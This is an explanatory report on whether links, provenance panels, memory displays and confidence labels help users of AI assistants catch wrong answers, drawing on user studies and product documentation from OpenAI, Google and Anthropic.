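Links alone work better than explanations alone when the AI is right less than about 75% of the time. Links do 14.6 percentage points better than explanations when the AI is wrong and 4.8 points worse when it is right, so the two are equal when the AI's accuracy is 14.6/(14.6 + 4.8), or 75%. Above that, explanations alone work better, because wrong answers are rarer and the main danger is that people reject right ones. Offering both works better than explanations alone at any accuracy, and better than links alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

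The 75% figure is very uncertain. Each percentage is based on 308 answers, so the 4.8-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. If the real gap were zero, links would be at least as good as explanations no matter how accurate the AI was.

The projection also assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, which is doubtful. Someone who has used an assistant for months and found it nearly always right will probably accept more of its answers and open fewer links. They would reject fewer right answers than the participants did, but might also catch fewer wrong ones.

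Another problem is that the researchers deliberately chose hard questions. They tried 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly, which is worse than guessing, so people tended to start with the wrong idea. Without an explanation or links, they agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones (78.2% compared with 67.2%). This helps explain why, in the bottom row of the table, a person who accepted everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time would beat all four designs by a wide margin. On ordinary questions, people would probably reject far fewer right answers, and the break-even point could be very different.

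### Tracing a number back to a calculation

Kim and colleagues studied facts that a user can look up on a web page. When an AI calculates a number from a company's own data, there may be no page to link to, and the user needs to see the calculation.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a product manager who gives Google's Gemini a record of visits to an online shop and asks whether international customers on mobile phones are having problems. Gemini replies that South Africa stands out because 31.30% of users there leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to check out.

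The obvious question is 31.30% of whom. Gemini lets her open the Python code it wrote, but the answer is spread over two pieces of code, and she doesn't program. One piece shows that 67.3% of South African mobile users put something in the cart, and the other that 36% reached the checkout. Gemini subtracted one from the other:

67.3% − 36% = 31.3%

The 31% figure is therefore a share of all South African mobile users. Among those who had put something in the cart, the share would be 31.3/67.3, or about 47%. A manager who thought the 31% applied to that group would underestimate the problem by a third.

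Law and colleagues built a system that keeps the steps behind each figure and attaches them to the sentence. It works like this:

1. The language model doesn't write code. It calls ready-made tools that select a group of visits, such as those on mobile phones from South Africa, and then calculate something about the group, such as how many visitors reached each stage of a purchase.
2. The software stores the selections and the results together in one cell of a table, and gives each result its own label.
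3. When the model writes its answer, it wraps each figure in a hidden tag with the labels of the results it used. For 31.3%, the tag contains the label for the cart figure, a minus sign and the label for the checkout figure.
4. When the user points at the figure, a panel shows the selections, the stages of the purchase and the subtraction.

The panel shows calculations that the software actually ran, which makes it more faithful than a source that a program finds after the answer is written. It also shows users what the number measures, which helps them notice a number from the wrong place. But the model still chooses the words around the number and can describe a correct result wrongly. The system covers only nine kinds of operation, chosen with the help of an analyst who works with this sort of data.

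The same tools can check claims that someone else wrote. A second AI agent redoes the calculation, marks correct claims in blue and incorrect ones in red, and shows the steps it used. The panel shows how the checker got its number, but the writer may have reached the original claim in a different way.

Law and colleagues tested the panels in two online experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved some data analysis. Participants read ten statements about an online shop and rated how accurate each one seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group of 30 saw only the statements, another also saw Python code and its output, and the third saw the panels.

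In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct. In the second, four were wrong. One was that the shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the real figure was 1,844. Another was that 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but that figure was for all ages.

| Average rating | First experiment, correct statements | Second experiment, correct statements | Second experiment, wrong statements |
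|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| With code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| With panels | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without any support, people rated wrong statements as slightly more accurate than correct ones. Code and panels both made correct statements seem more accurate, with no significant difference between them. Panels helped far more than code with wrong statements. Some people who saw code missed the errors, including one who wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

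However, the interface marked the wrong claims in red and highlighted the conflicting step, so participants didn't have to find the errors themselves. The red marking could largely explain the low ratings, and no group saw the steps without it. In a real product, the checker would have to detect the errors first, and it would miss some.

The panels were already on the screen, so participants didn't have to open them either. In the product, users have to point at a figure to see its steps, and the click rates for web sources suggest that many wouldn't bother.

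Both experiments measured perceived accuracy and didn't require participants to make any decisions. Law and colleagues point out that a person may recognize a wrong claim without knowing how to correct it. The product manager might learn from a red mark that a figure is wrong and still not know whether to redesign the checkout page.

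## Can users see and correct the personal context behind an answer?

Tracing a figure to its source doesn't help much if the assistant has the wrong facts about the user. For example, it might still have the old health plan of the patient with the bad knee. The patient also needs to see which stored facts the assistant used and be able to change them.

### What shapes an answer besides the question

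Software usually adds other text to a question before the model answers it, and the user doesn't see most of that text. The table lists the main inputs and how each could affect the answer about physiotherapy.

| Input | What it is | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Standing orders from the company that runs the assistant | "Keep answers short", so the assistant leaves out the referral rule |
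| Custom instructions | The user's own standing orders | "Don't give me caveats", with the same result |
| Saved memories | Facts stored as separate items | The old plan's name |
| Past chats | Text from earlier conversations | The chat last November about the old plan |
| Files | Documents the user has uploaded | A copy of last year's plan |
| Connected email | Messages the assistant can search | A welcome letter from the old insurer |
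| Search results | Web pages found for this question | An outdated page on the insurer's site |
| Model version | The model that writes the answer | A different model might ask which plan the user has |

These inputs also affect each other. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details to improve a web search, for example by adding someone's diet to a search for restaurants. If it added the old plan's name to a search about physiotherapy, every page it found could be about the old plan, and all the citations could support the same wrong answer.

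Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists information that Gemini collects, including Search and YouTube history, the URL of a page open in Chrome, and a general location that can come from the home or work address in a Google Account. Like any privacy policy, the notice doesn't show which of these affected a particular answer.

ChatGPT now shows some of these inputs under the answer, in a list that OpenAI calls memory sources. UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026), a company blog post, dates the launch to May 5, 2026. The list can include saved memories, past chats and custom instructions on every consumer plan. Plus and Pro subscribers may also see files and Gmail messages, according to a copy of OpenAI's release note on Devicebase.

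OpenAI doesn't say that the list can include the operator's instructions or the model version. The operator's instructions could matter a lot in a company's own assistant. If an insurer told its assistant to suggest home exercises before physiotherapy, a patient could read a complete list of their own memories and not see that instruction.

Gemini had a simpler display much earlier, in November 2024. When an answer used something the user had asked Gemini to save, the sources under it included the line "Your saved info", as TechWiser's *Google Gemini Now Remembers Your Preferences in Memory Like ChatGPT* (2024) reported. In 2025, Google let Gemini draw on past chats and told users that answers may show when those chats were a source, according to Android Authority.

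### Correcting an outdated fact in ChatGPT

Suppose the patient got the answer about 20 sessions from ChatGPT. They could correct the plan like this:

1. They tap Sources below the answer. The list shows a saved memory with the old plan's name and the November chat that it came from.
2. They correct the saved memory to name the new plan. They could delete it instead, but then ChatGPT might not know about the new plan either.
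3. They look for the old plan's name everywhere else that ChatGPT might find it.
4. They ask the question again.

The third step takes the most work. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting one leaves the other in place. To remove a remembered fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. They must also remove the fact from the memory summary (a page describing what ChatGPT has learned about them), other chats, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The patient's old plan could easily be in all of these, since people tend to keep insurance documents and get a lot of email about their insurance.

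Each control leaves something behind.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions of the plan in past chats |
| Deletes the November chat | The chat is gone | Any separate memory saved from it |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the plan less often | The chat, file or email with the plan's name |
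| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT can't open Gmail in future | Chats that already used emails |
| Turns Memory off | ChatGPT stops personalizing answers from memory | Past chats, which it may learn from again if the user turns Memory back on |

Deletions may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Even with Memory off, ChatGPT can use limited personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

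"Don't mention this again" works better for a painful subject, such as a breakup, than for a mistake. OpenAI promises only that it reduces references to the information. If the old plan still influenced answers but ChatGPT stopped mentioning it, the error would be harder for the patient to notice.

The list of sources has limits too. UD claims that users can see "exactly" which items shaped an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. So a user who finds no errors in the list can't be sure that the personal context was right. Whether the listed items influenced the answer is a separate question of faithfulness. The list also disappears when someone shares a chat through a link. If the patient shared the answer with their partner this way, the partner would see the 20 sessions but not the list that could reveal the old plan.

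According to OpenAI, the memory summary may also leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that aren't displayed individually. The patient could read the whole summary, find no mention of insurance, and get another answer based on the old plan the next day.

### Why corrections don't always work

A correct entry in memory doesn't guarantee that the assistant will act on it. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Ruchika Joshi (2025) reports that she repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time rather than in a list. ChatGPT saved several entries recording this preference but didn't reliably follow it. She also asked ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life, and its reply only partly matched the saved memories in her settings. OpenAI has changed the system since then, so newer versions may do better.

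Corrections can also get lost over time. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an AI companion for emotional support to use for 14 days. The companion was supposed to carry users' corrections into later sessions, but forgotten corrections were one of the problems that came up. Participants still rated its guidance as more helpful as the days went on.

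The same study shows why a company can't rely on users to notice when an assistant has the wrong idea about them. The companion estimated people's emotions from what they told it, and the researchers compared its estimates with the participants' own ratings. People felt understood when the companion asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings, largely regardless of how accurate its estimates were.

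OpenAI has tried to reduce the need for corrections by updating memories automatically. In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved facts when users asked it to, and these tended to go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews many past chats and writes an overall description of the user. OpenAI introduced the process in 2025 and released a much more capable version in June 2026. After a trip, for example, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

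In OpenAI's example of an outdated memory, a user back home in California asks for takeout that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests 24-hour restaurants in Singapore. That mistake is easy to notice. An answer based on the wrong health plan is much harder to spot, because it looks a lot like an answer about the right one.

It is also harder to fix automatically. A trip has an end date, but a chat about insurance in November contains no hint that the user will change jobs in March. Unless the user mentions the new job or plan somewhere ChatGPT can find it, the background process has no new information to use. OpenAI reports a substantial improvement on its own test questions where the right answer depends on the passage of time, but the test did not measure whether users could catch the remaining errors.

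### Naming the context in the answer

In some of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT discloses personal context more simply, by stating it in the answer. When a user asks what they need to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography, ChatGPT begins by naming the camera, housing and flashes it assumes they have. A user who had sold that camera would see the mistake in the first line, without opening a list.

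In another example, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore and advises against the city's open-air food courts on the first night, "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have complained about one bad table and have no general objection to food courts. Since the answer includes the reason, they can disagree with it. If ChatGPT had left the food courts out without explanation, they might never have known that a remembered preference was the reason.

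The insurance assistant could do the same by starting its answer with "On the plan you mentioned last November". This adds a few words, but people rarely click on sources, and it puts the most likely mistake where they are already looking. Doing this for every preference would be tedious, so it makes most sense for facts that can change and would alter the answer. However, the model writes these phrases itself, and it could name one memory when another influenced the answer more.

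### Gemini's stored profile

By late October 2026, Google had begun offering a page called Memory summary, which shows what Gemini has learned about a user from past chats. Gemini lists the main details in categories such as personal data, career and interests. Users can rewrite or delete any line, or type a request for a change, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Gemini keeps a dated history of the changes.

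The history could help the patient work out what went wrong. If it shows that Gemini added the old plan in November and nobody has changed it since, the patient knows to be suspicious of any insurance advice from after March.

Before Gemini got its memory summary page, some users had complained on Google's developer forum that they couldn't edit or delete individual memories, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete*.

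A TechRadar reviewer who tried Gemini's new memory summary page found that Gemini had confused his interests with experiments he had run to test it. In *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, he points out that such a mistake may seem harmless until it affects unrelated conversations. Gemini asked follow-up questions when a correction request was unclear.

Deleting a fact from Gemini's summary doesn't delete the chat it came from, and the same is true of ChatGPT. Turning off Gemini's memory stops it from saving new facts but keeps the old ones. Users have to delete those in the summary or by removing the chats they came from. A separate setting, Keep Activity, controls whether Google saves chats to the user's account.

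Many people can't use the page yet. In the United States, Google limits it to adults with a paid AI plan, although Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes getting it on a free account. Google doesn't offer it in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja zdradza, co o tobie wie. Teraz możesz edytować jej pamięć*. European law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and Google lists the summary as one way to correct it for those who have access. Everyone else can send a request through the help center or from the menu below an answer.

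### Claude's notices

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also builds a memory from past chats by default on individual plans, and users can review and edit what it saves. Claude saves sensitive topics only if the user has turned on a setting for them, and it shows a notice each time it does, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Even with the setting on, it doesn't store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

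A notice like this lets the user catch a misunderstanding before it affects any answer. It wouldn't have helped with the insurance plan, because the plan's name was correct when the assistant saved it.

Since August 2026, Claude has shared one memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, where it carries out tasks for users. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reported that users can't turn the memory off in Cowork while keeping it on in chats. An outdated fact from a chat could therefore affect a task, such as filling in a form, where the user may not see an answer to check. But Claude keeps separate memories for projects, which group related chats and documents, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*.

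### What each kind of disclosure misses

ChatGPT's memory sources show what went into one answer, while Gemini's Memory summary and ChatGPT's own summary show what the assistant has stored about a person. These two kinds of display help with different problems.

| Problem | List under the answer | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|
| The answer used the old plan | Shows the old plan, if the list is complete | May show the old plan, but not that this answer used it |
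| A stored fact is wrong but hasn't affected an answer yet | Shows nothing | Shows the error, if the summary includes it |
| The assistant overlooked a chat about the new plan | Shows only what the assistant used | May reveal that the new plan is missing |
| The old plan's name came from an email | May show the email | May not include it |

A list of personal context under an answer is useful when someone wants to check that answer, and the items in it are few and relevant. A profile only helps people who read it in the settings from time to time, probably without a specific error in mind. Someone who has just changed jobs would benefit from reading it, but they may have more urgent concerns.

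An assistant with both a profile and a list of the context behind each answer could link the two. If the patient found the old plan in the list under an answer, a link could open the matching line in the profile, along with every chat, file and email that mentions the plan. The patient could then correct them all at once. ChatGPT's list lets users open or edit individual items, but OpenAI still describes the cleanup as a series of separate deletions.

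### What users want from memory

People often don't choose what an assistant stores. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user, and more than a third of the users had health information in memory.

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Memory meant they didn't have to keep explaining the same needs. A user can tell an assistant once that they read with a screen reader, for example, and get suitable formatting from then on. But disability information also turned up where it didn't belong. A diagnosis that someone mentions in a question about medication can reappear when they plan dinner, or affect the answer to a question they ask for someone else.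 The interviewer, who is disabled herself, had an assistant that put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

Personal facts can cause problems even when they are correct. If the list of sources shows that an assistant used a user's accurate diagnosis to plan a dinner, the user has nothing to correct but needs a way to limit the diagnosis to medical questions. Joshi calls for the same kind of separation between health and work, since an assistant could reveal a user's disability in an email it drafts to their employer.

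The participants wanted control over where the assistant uses a piece of information, where it came from, how long the company keeps it and who has access. They were less keen on deciding message by message. Of the eight who discussed switches for individual messages, four didn't want them. Twelve interviews can reveal problems like these but can't show how common they are.

### Should some information stay out of memory?

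Some researchers think assistants shouldn't store certain information in the first place. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the information into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences and taboo activities as well as more obvious kinds of sensitive data. Only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something could take the survey, so it can't show how common this is among users.

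Xu and colleagues argue that information can be useful in one conversation without being worth keeping. Someone may need to describe a crisis to get good advice but never want the assistant to bring it up again. Existing controls handle this poorly. Turning memory off also loses everything the user wants the assistant to keep, and deleting items one by one requires the user to find them first. Temporary chats stay out of memory, but users have to choose one before they start and may not realize until later that they have said something private.

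FENCE, a research system, lets users set standing rules for what an AI assistant remembers. The user picks categories of information, and FENCE detects conversations that contain them and keeps those conversations out of memory. The assistant can still use the information in the current chat, and the user can make exceptions. Fifteen people tried FENCE and ordinary memory controls on the same task. They described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and felt they understood much better what the assistant would remember and why.

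A rule like this can also block useful updates. FENCE keeps whole conversations out of memory, so if the patient mentioned their new health plan while talking about a painful divorce, the assistant might never save the new plan. It would then keep using the old one unless the user made an exception.

The interviews with disabled adults suggest that a rule against storing health information could also make a blind user explain their needs again in every new chat, which memory had spared them. Participants usually told assistants what they needed rather than naming a diagnosis, so a rule might allow "describe images in detail" and block the diagnosis, though software may not always be able to tell the two apart.

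### Does showing personal context help people catch errors?

These studies mostly measured what people want and how they feel about a system. Xu and colleagues also cite research in which people's opinion of a chatbot with memory improved when they could see the memory and fell when they couldn't. None of this shows whether users are more likely to notice when an answer is based on an outdated fact, or to make better decisions afterwards.

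A simple formula gives an idea of how much a list under the answer could help:

share of errors caught through the list = share of users who open it × share of cases where it includes the wrong item × share of users who recognize that the item is wrong

Kim and colleagues found that people clicked on at least one link in about 26% of the answers that had links. Suppose that users open a list of memories equally often, that the list includes the wrong item 90% of the time, and that 80% of users who see it recognize the problem. The last two figures are guesses.

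0.26 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 19%

If users opened the list as rarely as they click on sources in Google's AI Overviews, about 1% of the time, they would catch less than 1% of these errors. If the answer named the plan in its first line and everyone read that line, users would catch 72% of them.

People may be better at checking personal context than sources, because they know more about their own lives than the assistant does. The patient has to read a clause carefully to find the referral rule, but they can recognize the name of their old insurer at a glance if the assistant shows it.

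Showing users the personal context behind an answer could make them reject correct answers. Someone who sees an old chat listed may assume the answer is out of date, even if the chat didn't affect it. Others may dislike seeing their private emails listed and stop trusting the assistant altogether.

An experiment could test whether showing personal context helps users catch errors by giving participants some answers based on current facts about them and others based on outdated ones. The researchers would randomly choose whether to hide the personal context, put it in a list participants can open, or state it in the first line of the answer. They would then measure how many wrong answers participants caught, how many right ones participants rejected, and how good their final decisions were. The facts would have to come from participants' own lives, because someone playing an invented patient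 has no reason to notice that an insurance plan is out of date.

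## Does showing the AI's confidence help people judge an answer?

An assistant can also tell the user how likely its answer is to be right. If the physiotherapy answer were labelled "85% confident", the patient could read that in a second, without opening a plan document or a list of memories. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the number is and what the patient does after reading it.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

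A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each possible next token. Software can turn these probabilities into a confidence figure. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, it can show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of "true". But many companies don't give outside developers access to these probabilities, and a word can have a low probability just because other wordings would also work.

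Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This takes more computation, and it misses errors that the model makes every time. For example, an assistant with the patient's old plan in memory might answer "20 sessions" all ten times it is asked.

Asking the model for a percentage is simpler and works with any model. But the percentage is generated text, like the rest of the answer, and may not reflect what the model has computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether their answers are right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated figures to match the internal signal made them much more accurate.

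A separate program, such as a citation checker, can also check the answer, and the product can report how often answers that pass are right. That figure covers only what the program checks, so an answer that accurately cites the wrong plan could still pass.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it marks 100 answers "85% confident" and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers often group answers by stated confidence, measure the size of this gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They call this average the expected calibration error.

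The company could remove the error by marking all 100 answers "70% confident". Users would then know how often the assistant is right, but not which 30 answers were wrong. To help with that, the figures need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. The table shows three ways of marking the same 100 answers, and what would happen if a user had time to check the 40 least confident.

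| Confidence shown | Right answers | Well calibrated? | Wrong answers among the 40 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | No | About 12 |
| 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | About 12 |
| 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 54 of 60 and 16 of 40 | Yes | 24 |

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is about 0.79 for the bottom row of the table and 0.5 for the other two.

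That 0.79 is typical of real systems. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example of the practical effect, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Users would get fewer than 40 answers for every 100 questions.

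### How well calibrated are current models?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a percentage for each answer. It scored them with the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all of its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%.

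The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence figures, so a good (low) score can be hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence figures must have at least partly separated right answers from wrong ones.

One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. But the questions were unusual. One asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book, and another for the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Newer models have since come out, and a good score on these questions wouldn't guarantee good figures for questions about insurance.

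A recent model was far too confident on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved 9.

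The AI's forecasts were still somewhat informative, with an AUC of 0.71. The AI solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but shouldn't take the percentages literally.

These were forecasts of success on a problem, not confidence in a finished answer. Keeping only forecasts above 50% may also have made the model look worse. If its forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, that cutoff would keep more of the ones that were too high.

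### What people think "85% confident" means

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can mislead people who misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly. The participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medication's side effects, with confidence displays such as "85%" or "high". All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant.

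| What people took confidence to mean | What "85% confident" would imply about the insurance answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 85 in 100 answers like this are right |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | Most of it is right, but some details are wrong |
| The share of the answer that comes from the cited source | Most of it comes from the plan document |
| Agreement among sources | Most of the pages the assistant found say 20 sessions |
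| The AI has already checked | There is no need to open the plan document |

Several people changed how they interpreted the AI's confidence during the interview. One participant explained that if the AI was very confident, it must have verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". This interpretation is probably the most dangerous, because people who hold it treat a statement of doubt as a reason not to check. Others instead used the AI's confidence to decide how much research to do themselves.

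Most of the eight people preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. They were much more forgiving of a right answer with low confidence than of a wrong answer with high confidence. One said that a confident wrong answer would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI.

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Almost 95% said they checked some but not all of its answers, while 39 people said they never checked and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking up more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

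Most people said they wanted to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. For health questions, 79% said this was important, compared with 77% for legal questions, 59% for everyday ones and 42% for role-playing and games. These are self-reports, and browsing records suggest that people open far fewer sources than they claim. The two don't necessarily conflict, though, since someone who checks one answer a month could truthfully say that they sometimes check.

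### Do labels change how accurate an answer seems?

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers randomly chose whether the answer was right and what appeared with it. Some people saw only the answer, and some saw the answer with source icons. The rest saw a signal of high or low confidence, which could be a small label, a larger speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

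The confidence signal affected participants' ratings of an answer's accuracy about as much as whether the answer was right. On a scale of 1 to 5, answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62. The same participants gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. (Including people who saw no signal, the averages for right and wrong answers were 3.78 and 3.63.)

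Both effects were small. Wrong answers, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, still averaged well above the midpoint of 3. The two effects didn't interact significantly, so they should roughly add up. A wrong answer with a high-confidence signal would then seem about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one.

The researchers assigned the signals regardless of whether the answers were correct. The experiment shows that people respond to confidence signals, but it can't show whether accurate signals would help them.

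Interviewees had mostly preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages received the lowest trust ratings. These differences between designs disappeared once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right. Trust then rose by about 0.5 points for right answers and fell by 1.4 for wrong ones. On average, people who had seen a high-confidence signal lost more trust than those who had seen a low-confidence one, perhaps partly because their trust had started higher. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays should err on the side of caution.

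Participants only gave their impressions of a single screenshot. They couldn't open a source or ask another question, and they didn't have to decide anything. Someone about to take the blood pressure drug might read the answer's label more carefully, or ignore it and call a pharmacist.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Some of the researchers who tested links and explanations had earlier measured how expressions of doubt affect people's decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight hard yes/no medical questions in September 2023. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. For two groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). Participants could also use any other resources.

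| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer | Reported searching the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points. Kim, Liao and colleagues attribute the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted many. Doubt expressed in general terms produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the two wordings was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first person works better.

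The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so these expressions couldn't help anyone tell which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more cautious with an AI that was right only half the time. People without the AI did best, mostly by searching the web. Extra caution would help much less with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

Small changes in how an AI words its confidence may greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's", and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the exact figures are very uncertain. Microsoft recommends first-person expressions of doubt in its design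 guidance but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them with a product's actual users.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If an assistant expressed doubt only when its confidence was low, users might learn which answers to question. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 people and three older models, including GPT-3.5. They calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Participants saw only the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

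The models' own confidence figures distinguished right answers from wrong ones better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78) than participants' estimates did (0.59 to 0.60). The models therefore had useful information about their likely errors that was missing from the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. To simulate an assistant that chose its wording well, they kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But no one in the study used an assistant whose wording was consistently reliable. If they had, they might have learned to rely on its wording more over time.

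Participants did not become more accurate in their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI. Across these experiments, when people rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

### Highlighting the uncertain parts

A single score doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions and could open links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score. Another saw the answer broken into arguments for and against its main claim, with a score for each. A third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red, and the fourth saw no uncertainty display. The AI was right on four of the eight questions. Unlike in the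 earlier experiments, the scores came from a real model, GPT-4o mini.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Highlighting words made people accept about 6 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. It was the only display that significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI. This may be because most words in an answer have little or no highlighting, which readers may take as a sign that those parts are correct.

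None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of final answers. When people saw scores for individual arguments, they were less likely to click links, and they searched the web for about 25% of questions, compared with 34% without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the display. That is reasonable only if the scores are reliable, and models' scores are often too high, even when the answer is wrong.

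Other work on highlighting has had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. They also cite an experiment in which programmers finished faster when the software highlighted code they would probably need to edit. Programmers can act on these highlights directly because they show where to make a change.

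Highlighting evidence can instead make people too ready to believe an answer. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems. When the supporting facts were highlighted, the students worked faster but were also more inclined to believe the answer.

### Warnings also cost right answers

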